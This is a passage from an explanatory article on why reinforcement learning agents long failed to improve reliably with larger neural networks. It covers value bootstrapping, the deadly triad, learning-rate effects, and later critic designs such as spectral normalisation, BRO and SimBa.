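# Why reinforcement learning agents did not improve reliably with larger networks, and what changed

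## What does it mean for a reinforcement learning agent to scale?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward later. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network makes or informs the agent's decisions. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, or parameters, and the number of parameters is the usual measure of its size.

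Networks for language and images improved steadily as researchers made them larger, but reinforcement learning agents mostly did not. In *Towards Deeper Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spectral Normalization*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) wrote that the best agents still often used small networks and improved mainly through new algorithms, at a time when language models already had billions of parameters.

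Saying that a reinforcement learning agent "scales" can mean that it improves with a larger network, that it improves with more training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes), or that small experiments can predict these improvements. More compute may help even when a larger network does not, because the compute can be used in other ways. Either improvement may also be real but too erratic to predict from small experiments. Telling these claims apart requires some knowledge of how an agent learns.

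### The learning loop

DQN, short for deep Q-network, is a convenient agent to follow. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained it to play seven Atari video games using only the screen image and the score. It beat all earlier methods on six of the games and a human expert on three.

At each step DQN receives the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and picks a joystick action. The game returns a new screen and a reward, which is the change in score, though during training the researchers counted any gain as +1 and any loss as −1. The agent stores the old state, the action, the reward and the new state as one record in a replay buffer, which holds the most recent million records. It then draws 32 records at random from the buffer and uses them to adjust its weights slightly. Training ran for 10 million frames.

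The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. DQN usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and sometimes takes a random one, so that it comes across situations it would otherwise miss. The random share fell from 100% to 10% over the first million frames. What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the total reward from now to the end of the episode, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ for every step of delay:

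R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a point that arrives 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point now. Such delays matter in practice because an action in an Atari game may affect the score only thousands of steps later.

Besides storing past steps, the replay buffer reduces two problems with learning from frames in order. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, which makes learning from them inefficient. The policy also determines the data. If the network currently favours moving left, most new screens show the left side of the game, and if it starts to favour moving right, the training data shifts to the right side. Mnih and colleagues warned that this feedback could trap the weights in a poor solution or make them diverge. Random draws from a million past steps average over many earlier versions of the policy, which reduces the feedback problem but does not remove it.

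### The value target

A value function predicts the return. DQN's version, written Q(s, a), estimates the return that follows from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. An image classifier trains on pictures that come with the right label. Nobody can give DQN the right value of a joystick movement, so the algorithm builds a target out of the reward just received and the network's own estimate for the next step:

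r + γQ(s', a')

Here s' is the next state, and a' is the action with the highest estimated value in that state. DQN then updates the network to reduce the squared difference between this target and Q(s, a).

Suppose the network's estimate for the current action is 4, the step gives no reward, and the best next action has an estimate of 5. With γ = 0.99, the target is 4.95, and the update raises the estimate slightly from 4. A few thousand updates later, the same network may output 6 for that next action. The target for the same stored record is then 5.94, although the game has not changed.

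Bootstrapping means training a value function on targets that include its own predictions for later states. Only the reward r in each target comes from the environment. If Q(s', a') is too high, the error spreads to Q(s, a) and then to the values of earlier states. In supervised learning, the targets stay fixed during training, but DQN's targets depend on the weights being trained, so Mnih and colleagues computed them with weights from an earlier iteration. Many later agents use a separate, slowly changing copy of the network, called the target network, to compute the targets.

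One-step targets also make learning slow, because a reward directly changes only the value of the state and action just before it and reaches earlier ones through many further updates. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) therefore also used n-step returns, which add up n real rewards before using the network's estimate for the rest.

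### Three families of algorithm

DQN is a value-based agent. It computes a value for every available action and takes the action with the highest value, without a separate policy network. This works for a joystick with at most 18 options but becomes awkward for a robot whose joints can each take any setting in a continuous range. DQN also learns off-policy, meaning it can learn from data gathered by older policies. Each stored record shows the reward and next state that followed an action, and it remains accurate whichever policy chose that action. The current network supplies the rest of the training target.

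Policy-gradient agents train the policy directly. The network outputs π(a|s), the probability of each action in a state, and the update moves the weights in the direction

∇ log π(a|s) · (R − b(s))

The first factor is the change in weights that makes the chosen action more likely. The second is the return R that followed, minus a baseline b(s). The update makes an action more probable if its return was above the baseline and less probable if it was below. The baseline is usually a learned value function, which makes R − b(s) an estimate of the action's advantage. The policy is then called the actor and the value function the critic.

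The best-known early version was A3C, which Mnih and his co-authors introduced in 2016. A2C is its synchronous form, in which parallel copies of the agent wait for one another before each update. These agents bootstrap too, because they cut the return off after a limited number of steps and use the critic to estimate the rest, but the actor chooses the actions and the critic evaluates them. They learn on-policy, from data that the current policy has just gathered, because the formula above averages over the current policy's actions, and earlier versions of the policy chose actions with different probabilities.

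*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which relaxes this a little. PPO collects a batch of fresh experience, makes several passes over it, then discards it and collects more. To keep the policy close to the one that gathered the batch, PPO takes the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2. This limit is called clipping. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no limit on how far the policy could move.

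The third family combines an actor with off-policy learning. The standard example is soft actor-critic (SAC), which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues presented in *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018). The critic learns from a replay buffer by bootstrapping, much as in DQN. The actor then adjusts its actions to raise the critic's output, so the critic's errors directly affect the policy. SAC also rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied. Its main attraction is that it needs less data. Haarnoja and colleagues objected that on-policy methods, among which they counted PPO, need new samples for every gradient step. This slightly overstates the problem for PPO, which makes several passes over each batch. Still, PPO uses each experience only a few times within minutes of collecting it, while SAC may reuse it long afterwards.

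### What a scaling law is

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to a set of training runs and that relates performance to model size, data or compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives a basic version in which the loss L (the model's error on data it has not seen) falls towards a floor L∞ as the resource X grows:

L = L∞ + A / X^α

Language models are the standard example of scaling. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) trained networks of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters to predict the next fragment of text. With ample data, the loss fell as a power of the parameter count, with an exponent of about 0.076 (the fit assumed no minimum loss above zero). Each doubling of the network cut the loss by about 5%. By this formula, a tenfold enlargement cuts the loss by roughly 16%, and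 halving the loss would take a network some 9,000 times larger. The gains are small but very steady, so a laboratory can use small training runs to plan a large one. The network's exact shape had little effect on the loss, even when the ratio of width to depth varied by a factor of 40.

Such a scaling law is a local empirical fit, as *From Approximation to Emergence* stresses, and can mislead outside the conditions that produced it. Kaplan's team recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. Two years later, Hoffmann's team found that model size and data should grow at the same pace. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history and gives two reasons why agents may not follow the language-model pattern at all. First, an agent's training data change as its policy changes, whereas a body of text stays fixed.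 Second, designers set rewards by hand, so the return need not improve smoothly. An agent may learn for a long time without its score changing and then gain many points at once.

### Parameters, interactions and updates

For a language model, training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × words (strictly, fragments of words) of training text. There are two main things to buy, a larger network and more text. An agent has a third. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, write the compute of an off-policy value-based agent as

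C ≈ 10 · N · B · σ · D

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of interactions with the environment, and σ is the number of updates per interaction, also called the replay ratio or the updates-to-data ratio. B is the batch size, the number of stored records in each update. The multiplier is 10 rather than 6 because the value target takes extra passes through the network.

DQN usually uses σ = 0.25, or one update for every four actions (Fedus et al., 2020, *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*). With batches of 32, the agent trains on each experience about eight times on average. In a buffer of a million experiences, the oldest come from a policy that is 250,000 updates old.

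Doubling N, σ or D, with everything else constant, doubles the compute, but each requires different resources. A larger network needs more memory, but much of the additional work can run in parallel. Fu, Rybkin and colleagues point out in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) that more updates per interaction must run one after another, so they take more time but hardly any more memory. More interactions require more use of the environment, which is easy with an Atari emulator and hard with a physical robot. Increasing one quantity can also reduce the need for another. For example, an agent that learns more from each experience can reach the same return with fewer experiences. A report that more compute helped is therefore incomplete unless it states which quantity the researchers increased.

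For years, game-playing agents improved through more interactions and updates while their networks stayed small. The 2013 DQN had about 0.7 million weights, judging by its layer sizes. An early way to improve on it was to run many copies in parallel. Mnih and colleagues reported in 2016 that Gorila, a distributed version of DQN that ran on 130 machines, significantly outperformed the original over 49 Atari games and matched its score on many of them more than 20 times faster. Their own A3C ran parallel copies on the processor cores of a single machine, and its training time fell roughly in proportion to the number of copies.

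Fedus and colleagues isolated part of this effect with Rainbow, a descendant of DQN. On 14 Atari games, they kept the network, the buffer size and the total number of updates constant and changed how much new experience the agent collected between updates. Collecting ten times as much raised the median score by 16.9%, while collecting a tenth as much lowered it by 56.8%. Collecting more also replaced old experience in the buffer sooner, so the result does not separate the effect of the quantity of data from that of its age. It does show that an agent can improve a good deal without a larger network.

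Results from increasing the number of updates are more mixed. Leading agents now commonly make four or more updates per step, and *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025) cites work in which raising this ratio tenfold or more greatly reduced the data an agent needed. But in *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), going from one update per eight steps to one per four lowered the scores of a DQN variant. *Topological Experience Replay* (2022) describes agents that mostly failed to benefit when the ratio rose from 0.25 to 2, and whose value estimates climbed well above the highest return the task allowed. One would expect this from bootstrapping if errors enter the targets faster than new experience corrects them.

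Researchers gave much less attention to the number of parameters. When Schulman's team compared PPO with A2C and another actor-critic agent, ACER, on 49 Atari games in 2017, all three used the same network design as the previous year's agents. PPO had the highest average reward over the whole of training on 30 games, and ACER had the highest final score on 28. PPO's policy network for the simulated robots had two hidden layers of 64 units each. These experiments compared learning rules and did not test whether any of the agents would have performed better with a larger network.

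## What happened when researchers enlarged the networks?

Agents stayed far smaller than language models throughout the 2010s. The 2015 version of DQN had about 1.7 million weights, judging by its layer sizes. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft II, had about 139 million parameters, and OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2, had about 158 million. OpenAI's language model GPT-2, from the same year, had 1.5 billion. A year later, GPT-3 had 175 billion, more than 1,000 times as many as OpenAI Five.

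AlphaStar and OpenAI Five were also unusual among agents. Researchers who enlarged the networks of more ordinary agents got results that were hard to interpret.

### Early tests on robots and Atari

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, compared three network shapes on two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged HalfCheetah. Their smallest network had two hidden layers of 64 units each, and their largest had hidden layers of 400 and 300 units. A Hopper policy has roughly 5,000 weights at the smallest size and 126,000 at the largest. They enlarged either the policy or the value network, left the other settings at their defaults, and trained for two million steps. Each score below is an average over five runs.

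| Algorithm | Enlarged network | Robot | Return with 64, 64 | Return with 400, 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | policy | Hopper | 2,790 | 61 |
| PPO | policy | HalfCheetah | 2,201 | −1,180 |
| PPO | value | Hopper | 2,790 | 2,704 |
| TRPO | policy | Hopper | 2,674 | 2,980 |
| DDPG | policy | HalfCheetah | 4,198 | 5,579 |
| ACKTR | policy | Hopper | 1,608 | 2,577 |
| ACKTR | value | Hopper | 1,930 | 152 |

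TRPO and ACKTR are policy-gradient methods that, like PPO, limit how much each update can change the policy. DDPG is an off-policy actor-critic method, like SAC.

PPO's performance collapsed on both robots when its policy network grew, but a larger value network made almost no difference on Hopper. ACKTR showed nearly the reverse pattern there. The study includes 30 such comparisons, counting different implementations of the same algorithm separately. The largest network had a higher average than the smallest in 12 of them, and many of the gaps were smaller than the uncertainty in the averages.

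Five runs are also too few to settle a close comparison. Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other chance events. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' learning curves differed by a statistically significant margin. Two network sizes could easily differ as much by luck, but PPO's fall from 2,790 to 61 is much too large to explain that way.

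A year later, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) initially guessed that larger networks would make learning more stable. The "deadly triad" is the combination of bootstrapping, off-policy learning and function approximation (using shared weights to estimate the values of many states), which can make value estimates grow without limit.

A toy problem shows how. State 1 leads to state 2, and all rewards are zero, so the correct value of both states is zero. The agent has a single weight w and estimates the values as w and 2w. If it trains only on state 1, its target is γ · 2w, and each update changes w in proportion to

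2γw − w = (2γ − 1)w

With γ = 0.99, a positive w grows at every update. The target grows twice as fast as the estimate, so the gap between them keeps widening. If γ is high enough, this happens even when the agent trains on both states equally often. But when the researchers gave the agent one more trainable parameter, the estimates rose sharply at first and then settled at zero. The researchers expected bigger networks to diverge less often because they can keep the values of different states more separate.

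Researchers tested variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, using four network sizes. Judging by their layer sizes, the networks had from about 44,000 to 2.7 million weights, and the second largest was about as big as the original DQN. The researchers combined size with other choices to get 336 configurations and ran each one three times per game, for about 20 million frames. Rewards lay between −1 and +1 and the discount factor γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, and any estimate above that had to be wrong.

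Under ordinary Q-learning, 53% of the runs with small networks produced absurd value estimates, and the share rose to 67% with larger ones. The researchers had expected it to fall. Double Q-learning, which chooses the next action with one copy of the network and evaluates it with another, kept the share near 10% at every size. Even so, the two largest networks achieved the best scores. However, the largest network tested was only about four times the size of the 2013 DQN.

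### Policy or critic, width or depth

In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) varied the sizes of the policy and value networks independently. They trained more than 250,000 agents across all their experiments. For network design, they sampled 4,000 random configurations on each of five simulated robots, with one to eight layers and 16 to 512 units per layer. They also randomized the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) and other choices, such as the starting weights. They compared the 95th-percentile score for each width, which is roughly the best score a researcher would get from 20 random attempts at the other choices.

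The best width for the policy network depended on the robot, and a policy network that was too narrow or too wide could perform much worse. Wider value networks had no apparent downside. On HalfCheetah, the best agents had only 16 to 32 units per layer in the policy network but 256 in the value network. Two hidden layers worked well for both networks on every robot. Scores were averaged over entire runs of one or two million steps, which favoured agents that learned quickly. A large network that started slowly but finished well would have scored poorly relative to its final performance.

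Ota, Jha and Kanezaki (2021) tested a much wider range of sizes in *Training Larger Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained SAC on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The policy takes a state of 111 numbers and controls eight joints. They combined five widths (128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 units per layer) with five depths (1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers). They ran five seeds, kept SAC's published settings, and recorded the highest average return over one million training steps.

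Wider networks did better at almost every depth, but adding layers did not consistently help at any width. In two-layer networks, returns kept rising as width increased to 2,048 units per layer. Returns fell when the researchers added layers to networks with 256 units per layer.

The total number of parameters cannot explain this pattern. The standard policy, with two layers of 256 units, has 96,520 parameters. Increasing the depth to sixteen layers raised the count to about 1 million and hurt performance, while increasing the width to 2,048 units raised it to about 4.4 million and helped. The paper's abstract says that "naively increasing network capacity does not improve performance", but its results grid supports this only for depth, not width, at least on Ant.

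Ota and colleagues looked for the cause by plotting how the critic's error changed as they moved its weights away from their final values. The wide network gave a smooth, nearly bowl-shaped surface and the deep one a rugged surface, on which training is more sensitive to its settings. Because they computed the targets for these plots after training had ended, the plots leave out the moving targets that make value learning unusual. They also argued against a common explanation for trouble with deep networks, that the training signal fades as it passes back through many layers. In the journal version, *A Framework for Training Larger Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Ota, Jha and Kanezaki dropped that argument and suggested that the starting weights might be responsible. In 2021, Bjorck's team blamed instability and tested a direct remedy for it.

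The researchers then built a larger agent with three additions. A separate network learned to predict the robot's next state and passed its internal features to the agent. Each layer received the outputs of all earlier layers, and the agent collected experience from 64 copies of the environment in parallel. The agent had more than 100 times as many weights as standard SAC. Its best return on Ant was 14,021, compared with 5,953 for the standard agent, and on a simulated humanoid it reached 14,858, compared with 6,093. On Hopper, the simplest robot, it did almost no better than the standard agent. Cutting the layers back to 256 units while keeping the three additions lowered the Ant return considerably, so size contributed to the improvement.

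These comparisons gave both agents the same number of weight updates but very different amounts of experience. Ota and colleagues report that the large agent took 1,362 environment steps and made 19.3 updates per second, or about 70 new steps per update, while standard SAC took one step per update. When they gave both agents the same number of environment steps, the large agent scored only 1,177 on the humanoid, because it had made too few updates. Without parallel collection, it scored 10,720 from the same number of steps, well above the standard agent's 6,093. The larger agent could therefore outperform the standard one without extra data, although the highest scores required much more. Similarly, in the 2021 grids, returns on Ant levelled off at around 8,000 as the networks widened without parallel collection, but kept rising with it.

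### Larger networks that did help

Some of the best evidence for larger networks came from games that generate new levels automatically. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe's team at OpenAI trained agents on some levels of CoinRun, a simple platform game, and tested them on new ones. A 15-layer convolutional network, borrowed from DeepMind's IMPALA agent, did better on the new levels than the three-layer network that DQN used. The two networks differed in layout as well as size.

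Cobbe and his colleagues isolated the effect of size better in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels. They kept the IMPALA layout and made it two and four times as wide. The wider networks learned from less experience and scored higher on unseen levels. The learning algorithm was PPO, which had collapsed with a larger policy on Hopper, so the algorithm alone does not determine whether size helps.

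AlphaStar reached the top rank of human StarCraft II players, and OpenAI Five beat the reigning Dota 2 world champions. Both trained largely by playing against versions of themselves, which supplied enormous amounts of experience and opponents that improved along with the agent. Their success shows that reinforcement learning can train networks of more than 100 million parameters, although AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games. How much the size contributed is unclear without knowing how well smaller networks would have done with the same training. Later work on AlphaZero-style board-game agents measured the effect of size, and in January 2023 the DreamerV3 and AdA papers also reported gains from larger networks.

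Even the papers that researchers cited as warnings against larger networks reported some benefits. According to Ota and colleagues, larger networks tended to perform better but were also more likely to diverge in two 2019 studies of value learning, *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* and *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, and in the Atari results of van Hasselt and colleagues.

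### Was the learning rate wrong for large networks?

Most of these experiments changed the network's size but kept the other settings that researchers had chosen for a small one. This is a serious weakness, especially for the learning rate. Under Adam, the usual method for turning errors into weight adjustments, the size of each weight's change depends mainly on the learning rate. A unit in a wide layer adds up more inputs, so many small weight changes can combine into a large change in its output. In *Scaling Laws for Single-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Hilton, Tang and Schulman found that the best Adam learning rate is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the width.

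By this rule, going from 64 to 400 units requires a learning rate about 2.5 times lower. Henderson and colleagues did not lower it, and they found that each PPO update changed the policy on average 33.5 times as much with the large network as with the small one. They measured this by KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. PPO depends on small policy changes, so overly large updates are a likely cause of its collapse. The researchers suggested that a large network might need a different learning rate or clipping limit, but without a run at a lower rate, it is unclear how much of the lost return that would have recovered.

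The same rule makes the Ant result for width more convincing. Under it, a network widened from 256 to 2,048 units needs a learning rate about 2.8 times lower, but Ota and colleagues kept the original rate. If the rule holds for SAC, their widest network did best even though its learning rate was too high. The rule concerns only width, so it doesn't explain why the deep networks failed.

The learning rate does not explain every bad result either. Andrychowicz and colleagues sampled rates from 0.00003 to 0.001, a much wider range than the rule would require for their networks, and overly wide policies still did badly on some robots. However, they used the same clipping limit and ten passes over each batch of experience at every width, and a wide policy might have needed changes to those settings too.

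### Did the agents have enough experience?

The robot studies mostly trained for one or two million steps, and van Hasselt and colleagues used a tenth of the usual 200 million Atari frames. Short runs let researchers test hundreds of configurations, but they capture only the early part of learning.

Limiting an agent's data can greatly reduce its performance. Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*, using MuZero, an agent that learns a model of the game and plans with it. When new experience was scarce, the agent used its latest network to compute improved training targets for stored positions, so the researchers could vary the amount of data while holding total computation constant. Across 57 Atari games, the median score was 127% of the human level with 20 million frames, 1,006% with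 200 million, and 1,332% with 2 billion. An agent's performance at 20 million frames may therefore be a poor predictor of its performance at 200 million.

Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, argues that even the ranking of agents can reverse as data grows. Her theoretical argument concerns regret, the total reward an agent loses over K episodes compared with the best possible policy. For a class of linear models, and leaving out constants and the length of an episode, the regret grows as

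d√K + √d · I · K

Here d is the number of features, which measures the size of the model, and I is the inherent Bellman error, the value error that remains because the model is too simple to represent the right answer. The first term comes from having to learn many features, and the second, which grows faster with K, comes from the poor fit.

After 20,000 episodes, the formula gives about 7,700 for a small model with d = 10 and I = 0.1, and about 14,300 for a large model with d = 100 and I = 0.001. Lower is better, so the small model is ahead. After a million episodes, the values are about 326,000 for the small model and 110,000 for the large one, so the large model is well ahead. A researcher who stopped at 20,000 episodes would conclude that the extra features were harmful.

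Korkmaz also compared Atari agents after 100,000 interactions, about 1/500 of the standard 200 million frames. The dueling network, a fairly simple design from 2016, reached a median of 23% of the human score. Three agents that predict the whole distribution of possible returns, not just the average, reached between 5% and 9%. Researchers had used such agents as baselines for short training runs because they had performed best in long ones.

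This evidence bears only indirectly on network size. The Atari comparison ranks different algorithms and does not enlarge any of them. The formula describes worst cases for linear models, so it shows that a reversal can happen, but not that one happened in the experiments on deep networks. Small data budgets also do not always favour small networks, since the wide SAC agents on Ant outperformed narrower ones within a million steps. The evidence is still a good reason to test whether a finding from a short run holds in a long one.

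The evidence up to early 2023 suggests that enlarging an agent's network did not reliably improve the agent with the settings and data budgets then in use. The outcome depended on the algorithm, the task, which network researchers enlarged and whether they made it wider or deeper. The evidence does not support the claim that larger networks are generally bad for reinforcement learning.

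## Does a larger network make value learning unstable?

The critic is an obvious suspect for these erratic results, because it trains on targets that contain its own predictions. The deadly triad of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data can make such a network diverge at any size. In the two-state problem from van Hasselt's team, with estimates w and 2w and no rewards, training only on state 1 with a learning rate α multiplies w at each update by

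1 + α(2γ − 1)

With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, the multiplier is 1.098, and 50 updates make w about 107 times as large.

Removing any part of the triad stops the growth. If each state had its own weight, training on state 1 would not change the value of state 2. If the target contained only real rewards, it would be zero, and w would shrink by a tenth at every update. If the agent trained on each state as often as its own policy visited it, the updates on state 2 would keep w from growing.

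A single weight is enough for this kind of divergence, so a large network is not necessary. Size can still affect how likely it is. Suppose a network computes each value as a weighted sum of features, and let φ(s) be the list of features for state s. An update on s changes the value of s in proportion to φ(s)·φ(s), the sum of its squared features. It changes the value of the next state s' in proportion to φ(s)·φ(s'). The target runs away from the estimate when

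γ φ(s)·φ(s') > φ(s)·φ(s)

In the example, the features are 1 and 2, and the condition holds because 1.98 is greater than 1. A wider network adds terms to both sums, so at a fixed learning rate each update moves the values further. This speeds up divergence where the condition already holds but does not make it hold. A larger network might also keep the states more separate, which would reduce φ(s)·φ(s'), but any such effect was too weak to stabilise the larger Atari networks under ordinary Q-learning. Extra layers add another risk because each layer can amplify the output of the one before.

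### Did the larger critics overfit?

Bjorck and colleagues examined the problem in DrQ, a version of SAC that learns from images. A convolutional encoder turns each image into a list of features, and two small networks, the actor and the critic, take that list as input. Both normally have two hidden layers. The researchers enlarged only the actor and critic, then trained on 15 simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with ten seeds per task and 500,000 samples per run.

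The larger networks used the feedforward block of a transformer, the design behind modern language models. Each block computes

x + W₂ · ReLU(W₁ · norm(x))

W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The function norm is layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales a layer's values to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The x at the front is a skip connection, which carries the input past the block unchanged. Normalisation and skip connections had made it possible to train very deep image and language networks.

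The critic had four of these blocks and the actor had two. Returns fell on many tasks, sometimes catastrophically, and rose on only a handful. Increasing the number of ordinary hidden layers from two to four gave similarly mixed results.

Bjorck's team compared the critics' losses on the replay buffer in cartpole swing-up, a task on which the large network did badly. The losses started at about the same level, but the large network's loss later rose dramatically. This is evidence against overfitting. With so few samples, a large critic might memorise the buffer and predict badly elsewhere, but its loss on the buffer should then be low. The large network's gradients, which determine the weight changes, were also larger. They kept growing during training and spiked sharply, especially in the actor.

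This is good evidence against simple memorisation, but less decisive than it would be in supervised learning. A critic helps produce its own targets, so growing values can raise the loss even if the network overfitted earlier. The comparison also covers only one task and averages five runs.

### Spectral normalisation

The spikes in the actor have a plausible cause in the way SAC trains it. The algorithm computes how the critic's output would change if the action changed slightly, then adjusts the actor to raise that output. This signal passes back through every layer of the critic. For plain stacked layers with ReLU, the critic's slope can be no greater than

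‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_N‖

Here ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which a weight matrix can stretch an input. If every layer has a factor of 1.5, the limit on the critic's slope is 2.25 for two layers and about 26 for eight, the number of linear layers in four transformer blocks. The real slope may be much smaller, but a deep critic can amplify changes in its input far more than a shallow one.

Spectral normalisation divides each matrix by its largest stretching factor, so that the factor becomes 1. Calculating the factor exactly would be slow, so the method estimates it by keeping two vectors and repeatedly multiplying them by the matrix, which lines them up with the direction that the matrix stretches most. Researchers had developed the technique for generative adversarial networks, in which an image generator also learns from a signal passed back through a second network. Bjorck and colleagues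 applied it to every linear layer of the actor and critic except the first and last.

The product formula leaves out the skip connections. A block's slope can reach 1 plus the slope of its main branch, so four blocks could amplify a signal sixteenfold even if every main branch had a slope of 1. Spectral normalisation therefore reduces the possible amplification without eliminating it.

The large normalised agent had a higher average return than standard DrQ on all 15 tasks, with a mean across tasks of 782, compared with 641. Training used about 17% more memory and 28% more time, a modest increase because the image encoder accounts for most of the computation. The comparison changes size and normalisation together, so it does not show how much of the gain came from size alone.

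Bjorck's team repeated the test with an agent based on DDPG. The table gives average returns after 500,000 frames.

| Task | Standard network | Large network | Large network with spectral normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup catch | 967 | 107 | 975 |
| Walker walk | 477 | 6 | 740 |
| Cartpole, sparse reward | 1,000 | 11 | 1,000 |
| Hopper stand | 404 | 3 | 797 |
| Reacher easy | 756 | 77 | 802 |

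The large network failed almost completely without spectral normalisation. With it, the same network at least matched the standard agent on every task.

### Larger critics with layer normalisation

Layer normalisation and skip connections were not enough in 2021, but three years later they became the basis of successful large critics. In *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*, Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2024) built BRO, an extension of SAC that learns from measurements such as joint angles and velocities, not images.

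BRO's critic begins with a linear layer, layer normalisation and ReLU. Each block then applies a linear layer, layer normalisation, ReLU, another linear layer and another layer normalisation, and adds the result to the block's input. The default critic has two blocks and about 5 million parameters, roughly seven times the usual size for SAC.

BRO also shrinks its weights slightly during training (weight decay), periodically resets the network, and uses a separate exploration policy that favours actions whose value might be high. It averages the two critics' estimates, whereas SAC usually takes the lower one to prevent overestimation. BRO makes ten updates per environment step.

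The researchers tested BRO on 40 tasks involving simulated robots, robot arms and muscles. After one million steps, BRO exceeded 80% of the maximum performance on 33 of them. A strong earlier version of SAC, which made 32 updates per step, did so on 18 tasks.

Nauman and colleagues compared two ways of using more compute. They varied the critic's size from 0.55 million to 26 million parameters, and the replay ratio, the number of updates per step, from 1 to 15. Performance improved greatly with size, levelling off at around 5 million parameters. More updates also helped, but less. The largest critic with one update per step clearly beat a small critic with 15, in about a third of the time.

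Ordinary SAC performed weakly when the researchers added only the new block. The other additions mattered less as the critic grew, and several gave no benefit at 26 million parameters. Resets still helped, although the largest critic without them nearly matched the standard version of BRO.

The researchers compared three critic designs inside the full BRO agent on the simulated dog tasks, which are among the hardest. The spectral design comes from Bjorck's team. All figures except the final return are averages over training.

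| | BRO critic | Spectral critic | Plain critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final return | 764 | 74 | 167 |
| Gradient size | 35.5 | 88 | 96,100 |
| Mean estimated value | 58 | 154 | 120,000 |
| Error against targets | 0.38 | 43,100 | 60.3 million |

The plain critic's gradients and values exploded, broadly as expected from the 2021 work. The spectral critic kept both moderate, but it had very large errors and scored even lower than the plain critic. A few extreme periods could dominate these averages. Even so, controlling the gradients did not ensure that the critic learned useful values.

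*SimBa* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a large critic could work without most of BRO's additions. SimBa changes the network but not the learning algorithm. It first standardises each input with a running mean and variance, so that inputs with large values do not dominate those with small values. A linear layer then turns the inputs into a vector of features. Each block applies layer normalisation, a linear layer four times as wide, ReLU and a linear layer that restores the original width, then adds the result to the block's input. A final layer normalisation comes just before the output.

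On three humanoid tasks, SAC with an ordinary network got worse as the network grew from 0.1 million to 17 million parameters, while SAC with SimBa kept improving. Across 51 tasks, SAC with SimBa matched or beat most of the leading agents while using less computing time. TD-MPC2, an agent that plans with a learned model, did better on one of the three groups of tasks but needed 2.5 times the compute.

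On the difficult dog and humanoid tasks, SimBa added 570 points to SAC's average return, 480 to DDPG's and 170 to TD-MPC2's. The researchers kept TD-MPC2's parameter count the same, so part of SimBa's benefit comes from its design rather than from extra parameters.

In the ablations, adding skip connections to a plain network raised the average return by 50 points, adding layer normalisation raised it by 150, and adding all the components together raised it by 550. The components may reinforce one another, but the standardised inputs also mattered. Applying layer or batch normalisation to the inputs gave little or no benefit. Standardising each observation once, before storing it, worked less well than standardising it at training time. Because the running statistics change, standardising before storage records identical observations as different numbers.

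Lee and colleagues attribute the gains to "simplicity bias", a tendency to learn smooth functions before intricate ones. They measured it by feeding a grid of inputs into untrained networks and checking how rapidly the outputs varied. Designs with smoother initial outputs improved more as they grew. This correlation is suggestive, but the experiments do not establish that simplicity itself caused the improvement, because they cover only a few designs and normalisation also changes the size of features and gradients.

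SimbaV2, the successor to SimBa, imposes stricter limits through *hyperspherical normalisation*, which rescales a vector to length 1 and so places it on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this to both the features and the weights.

The network first standardises its inputs, appends a constant and rescales the result to length 1. Without the constant, the inputs (1, 2) and (2, 4) would become identical. A linear layer and another rescaling produce the first features, h. Each block widens them, applies ReLU, narrows them again and rescales the result, which gives a proposed new vector h̃. The block then mixes the old and new vectors:

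h ← norm((1 − β)h + βh̃)

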